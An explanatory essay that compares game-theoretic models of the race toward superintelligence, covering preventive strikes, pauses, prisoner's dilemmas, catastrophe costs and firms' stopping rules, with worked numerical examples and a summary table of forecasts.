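In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues forecast that superpowers will race for superintelligence unless international coordination prevents it. If superintelligence is feasible, they expect the race to end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a laggard attacks before it is too late, or humans lose control of the AI. An attack becomes likely if progress is predictable or the leader fails to hide its programme, because the laggard can then see that it is about to lose.

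In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain why a nuclear-armed state that is behind in the race might risk attacking data centres and chip factories. A rival's superintelligence could permanently end that state's security by destroying its ability to retaliate, while an attack might lead only to a limited war.

The tree below is an illustration, not a model from any of these papers. It extends a game from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how the United States could reassure its rivals. In that game, the leader is going to gain an advantage, and the laggard must decide whether to fight before that happens. In the tree below, the Leader can also pause.

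```
Leader
├── pause ───────────────► BALANCE
└── race
    └── Laggard
        ├── strike ──────► WAR
        └── wait
            └── Leader
                ├── exploit the advantage ──► DOMINATION
                └── hold back ──────────────► COEXISTENCE
```

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | domination | coexistence | balance | war |
| Laggard | balance | coexistence | war | domination |

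At the last node, the Leader would exploit its advantage. The Laggard foresees this and would strike, because it prefers war to domination. The Leader foresees the strike and pauses, because it prefers a balance to war.

With these rankings, there is neither a war nor a race. If the Leader can also follow the argument for striking early, which is often used to explain how war starts, the prospect of a strike deters the Leader from racing. A war requires a further assumption.

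The solution relies on three comparisons, and swapping any one of them changes it:

| Change to the rankings | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | the Leader pauses | balance |
| Laggard prefers domination to war | the Leader races, the Laggard waits | domination |
| Leader prefers coexistence to domination | the Leader races, the Laggard waits | coexistence |
| Leader prefers war to a balance | the Leader races, the Laggard strikes | war |

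Three different swaps in the rankings, each made alone, lead to the three other endings in the tree, so an analyst who is unsure about all three comparisons can't rule out any of the four endings.

Few governments would choose a great-power war over a balance, so the last swap looks strange if pausing preserves the balance, as it does in the tree. If the Laggard would instead use the pause to overtake, the Leader is choosing between war now and being dominated later, and may well prefer war. This is closer to what Amadori and colleagues have in mind, because they assume that nothing stops the other side from racing. Whether both sides would pause may therefore matter more than how much either side fears war.

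### Adding loss of control

Suppose that once the Leader races, the Laggard has a third option of rushing out an unsafe system of its own. To keep chance out of the tree, assume that rushing would certainly end in loss of control, and that the Leader ranks that outcome below a balance. If the Laggard prefers loss of control to both domination and war, it rushes. The Leader foresees this and pauses. If the Laggard ranks both loss of control and war below domination, it waits, so the Leader races and wins.

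The Leader's own system might also escape its control. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that this would be no better for China than American dominance. If the Laggard ranks war above both, it strikes however likely each one is. The Leader's choice is harder if the Laggard would wait, because racing could then bring the Leader's best outcome or a disaster. A balance ranks between the two, so the Leader can't choose from a ranking alone. This is a good reason for most of the models below to use numbers.

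### Would a strike work?

The strongest objections to the tree concern the branch marked "strike". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

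These objections change the tree in different ways. If a strike would fail to stop the Leader, the Laggard would get both war and domination, which is worse than domination alone, so it waits and the Leader races. If the Laggard can't see how far the Leader has got, it has to guess, and the game no longer has perfect information. Katzke and Futerman accept that a laggard might not strike if it could not see the project, did not grasp its importance or thought it could still win, but they think a project this large would be very hard to hide.

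The rankings might be wrong too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes some actors who see a winner-take-all contest and others who see an ordinary technology race. A government in the second group wouldn't expect to be dominated if it fell behind, so it would have no reason to start a war. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but they note that a rival's fear of one could be enough to cause an attack. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating development could make the strategic situation more stable.

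### Can the leader promise restraint?

In the tree, the Laggard waits if it knows that the Leader would hold back, so a restrained Leader would like to announce its intentions. Patell and Guest show from the rankings alone that no signal in their basic model can separate restrained leaders from aggressive ones. If the Laggard believed the signal, an aggressive Leader would send it too, avoid war and exploit its advantage later. The same problem arose with the soft Challenger, who had an incentive to pose as a hard one.

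A promise can still work if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain from domination. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, keeping many of the leader's AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them. They admit this is speculative. Advanced AI might make a country so rich that today's penalties would seem trivial, or so strong that it could take the chips back.

The leader's government could also change. Let p be the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive by the time it has the advantage. If the Laggard would lose c from war and V from domination, it waits only if p is at most c/V. With V = 100, the limit is 40% if c = 40 and 80% if c = 80, even though the Laggard ranks war above domination in both cases.

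### Racing or holding back at the same time

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

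If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x and costs it c. It gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, so that the left side is 1.6. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5.0 | 4.0 |
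| Only the other accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |

At c = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. At c = 2 each country's top two outcomes are reversed, so it prefers mutual restraint to accelerating alone. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is a race, because a country that expects the other to accelerate still does better by accelerating.

If one country instead moved first at c = 2, and the other saw its choice before responding, the second would copy the first. Knowing this, the first would keep to the baseline, so backward induction would predict only mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues list non-simultaneous moves among their model's omissions, along with private information and countries that judge the risks differently. They mention backward induction only in passing, when discussing a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds.

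They also model a race of unknown length, in which each country chooses a fixed pace and earns something each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then possible even at c = 1. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, mutual restraint is an equilibrium as long as careful development earns at least about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 0.6. Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI still seems far away.

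Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is gloomier. Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

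### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing to a safe rival is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides.

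Any C above zero means that a state ranks catastrophe below losing the race. That isn't enough to make it pause. With two evenly matched states and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| below about 1.6 | both race |
| about 1.6 to 8.9 | both race, or both pause |
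| above about 8.9 | both pause |

A state with C = 1 sees the gap between losing and catastrophe as equal to the gap between winning and losing, and it still races. So governments ranking catastrophe last is not enough reason to forecast restraint.

A large lead changes the result. If the frontrunner would win 95% of the time when both pause, it pauses even if catastrophe is no worse than losing. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing, and it races unless C is above about 3.9.

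The model's "pause" is milder than the word "moratorium" suggests. A state that pauses can still win, so if two states pause, the result is a safe superintelligence and one winner. The results support slower, safer development better than they support a ban.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing expert statements, polls and new safety institutes. The trend is less steady than they suggest. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. The limits they mention include that the game is played only once, treats each country as a single actor and stops when the first superintelligence appears.

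### Why a greater danger might not slow the race

Tan (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, no matter who caused it, its size does not affect the decision to deploy first.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the first side to deploy has an 80% chance of a prize worth 10 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100 to each side. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −20, because the risk is the same and there is no prize. Deploying first is therefore better by 8, however bad the catastrophe is, so both sides race to deploy even though each expects a negative payoff. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

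The same thing happens in part of Abraham and colleagues' model. Once one country accelerates, c is the same whatever the other does, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan says they disagree because Abraham and colleagues ask whether to start a race, while he asks what to do once it is under way.

Tan's result also depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In the example, deploying first beats letting the rival do it, but each side would get 0 if neither deployed, so a side should hold back if that would make its rival hold back too.

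### Stopping when the rival can see it

Fudenberg and Koh examine that assumption in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Two firms advance at the same speed until each one stops, and stopping is permanent. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

There is a threshold at which it no longer pays to go on, even against a rival that stands still. If going on would raise a firm's profits by 10% a year, for example, it continues while the yearly risk of disaster is below 10% and stops when the risk is higher. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no firm goes past this threshold in any subgame-perfect equilibrium:

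1. If only one firm is still running at the threshold, it stops, because going on isn't worth the risk.
2. If both are still running, each knows that the other would see it stop and would then stop too.
3. Stopping is therefore better than continuing, since continuing wouldn't pay even if the rival stood still.

They attribute this result to "the logic of backward induction." The race has no fixed last move, so the reasoning starts from the last firm still in the race.

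The conclusion depends on each firm seeing what its rival does and trusting it. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each suspects the other is a type that never stops, much as a small doubt about the chain store kept newcomers out. Faster news can do harm at first, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

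In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose two tied firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they kept pace with safety research. Racing forever is then better for both only if it adds a disaster risk of less than 10% a year. Even when the added risk is higher, a firm may be tempted to break away, especially if it can hide its best systems from its rival for a long time.

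In this model, players race when risk is low and pace when it is high, and both are equilibria in between. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same pattern in a game where each player develops either always safely or always unsafely. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 52%, and both choices are equilibria between there and about 92%. In that middle range, a forecaster can't predict the outcome from the payoffs alone.

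There is some evidence about the firms' preferences. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he said. The question distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm would race even if its competitors paused, from a game in which restraint can last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that a joint pause would be better but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements are weak evidence, though, since a firm that intended to race could say the same.

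### What the forecasts commit themselves to

| Model | Moves | Payoffs | Equilibrium | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | a race, then perhaps a strike | argued in words | none named in its summary | domination, war or loss of control, unless states coordinate |
| Root | one-shot, then repeated | mathematical payoffs | dominant equilibrium in the first game | mutual sabotage, unless shared risks support cooperation |
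| Abraham and colleagues | simultaneous, once or in rounds | numbers | Nash and dominant-strategy | a race if being first is worth the added risk |
| Roussel and colleagues | one-shot | numbers | Nash | a pause if catastrophe is costly enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | each sees the other stop | numbers | subgame-perfect | firms stop by a threshold if they can see and trust each other |
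| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | speeds can change at any time | numbers | Markov-perfect (plans depend only on the current position) and subgame-perfect | racing at low risk, pacing at high risk |

The models can help identify what people disagree about. Someone who expects a race and someone who expects restraint may agree about the danger and disagree only about whether a rival would notice a pause and respond. Governments can make a pause easier to notice, for example by agreeing on ways to inspect each other's data centres.

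These models' forecasts are hard to score. Most predict what will happen if some quantity is large enough, but nobody has measured that quantity. Roussel and colleagues could explain a race by saying that C was below the threshold, or a pause by saying that it was above. Amadori and colleagues run more risk of being wrong because they name three endings, but they set no date, and their forecast applies only if states fail to coordinate and the technology works.

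*Racing to Ruin* makes a prediction that people could check sooner. If one of two leading firms saw the other stop for good because of the danger, it should soon stop too. If it kept going for years, its managers might have judged the risk to be lower, distrusted what they saw or cared about something other than profit. A forecaster could count this case against the model only if they had recorded the second firm's estimate of the risk before the first firm stopped.
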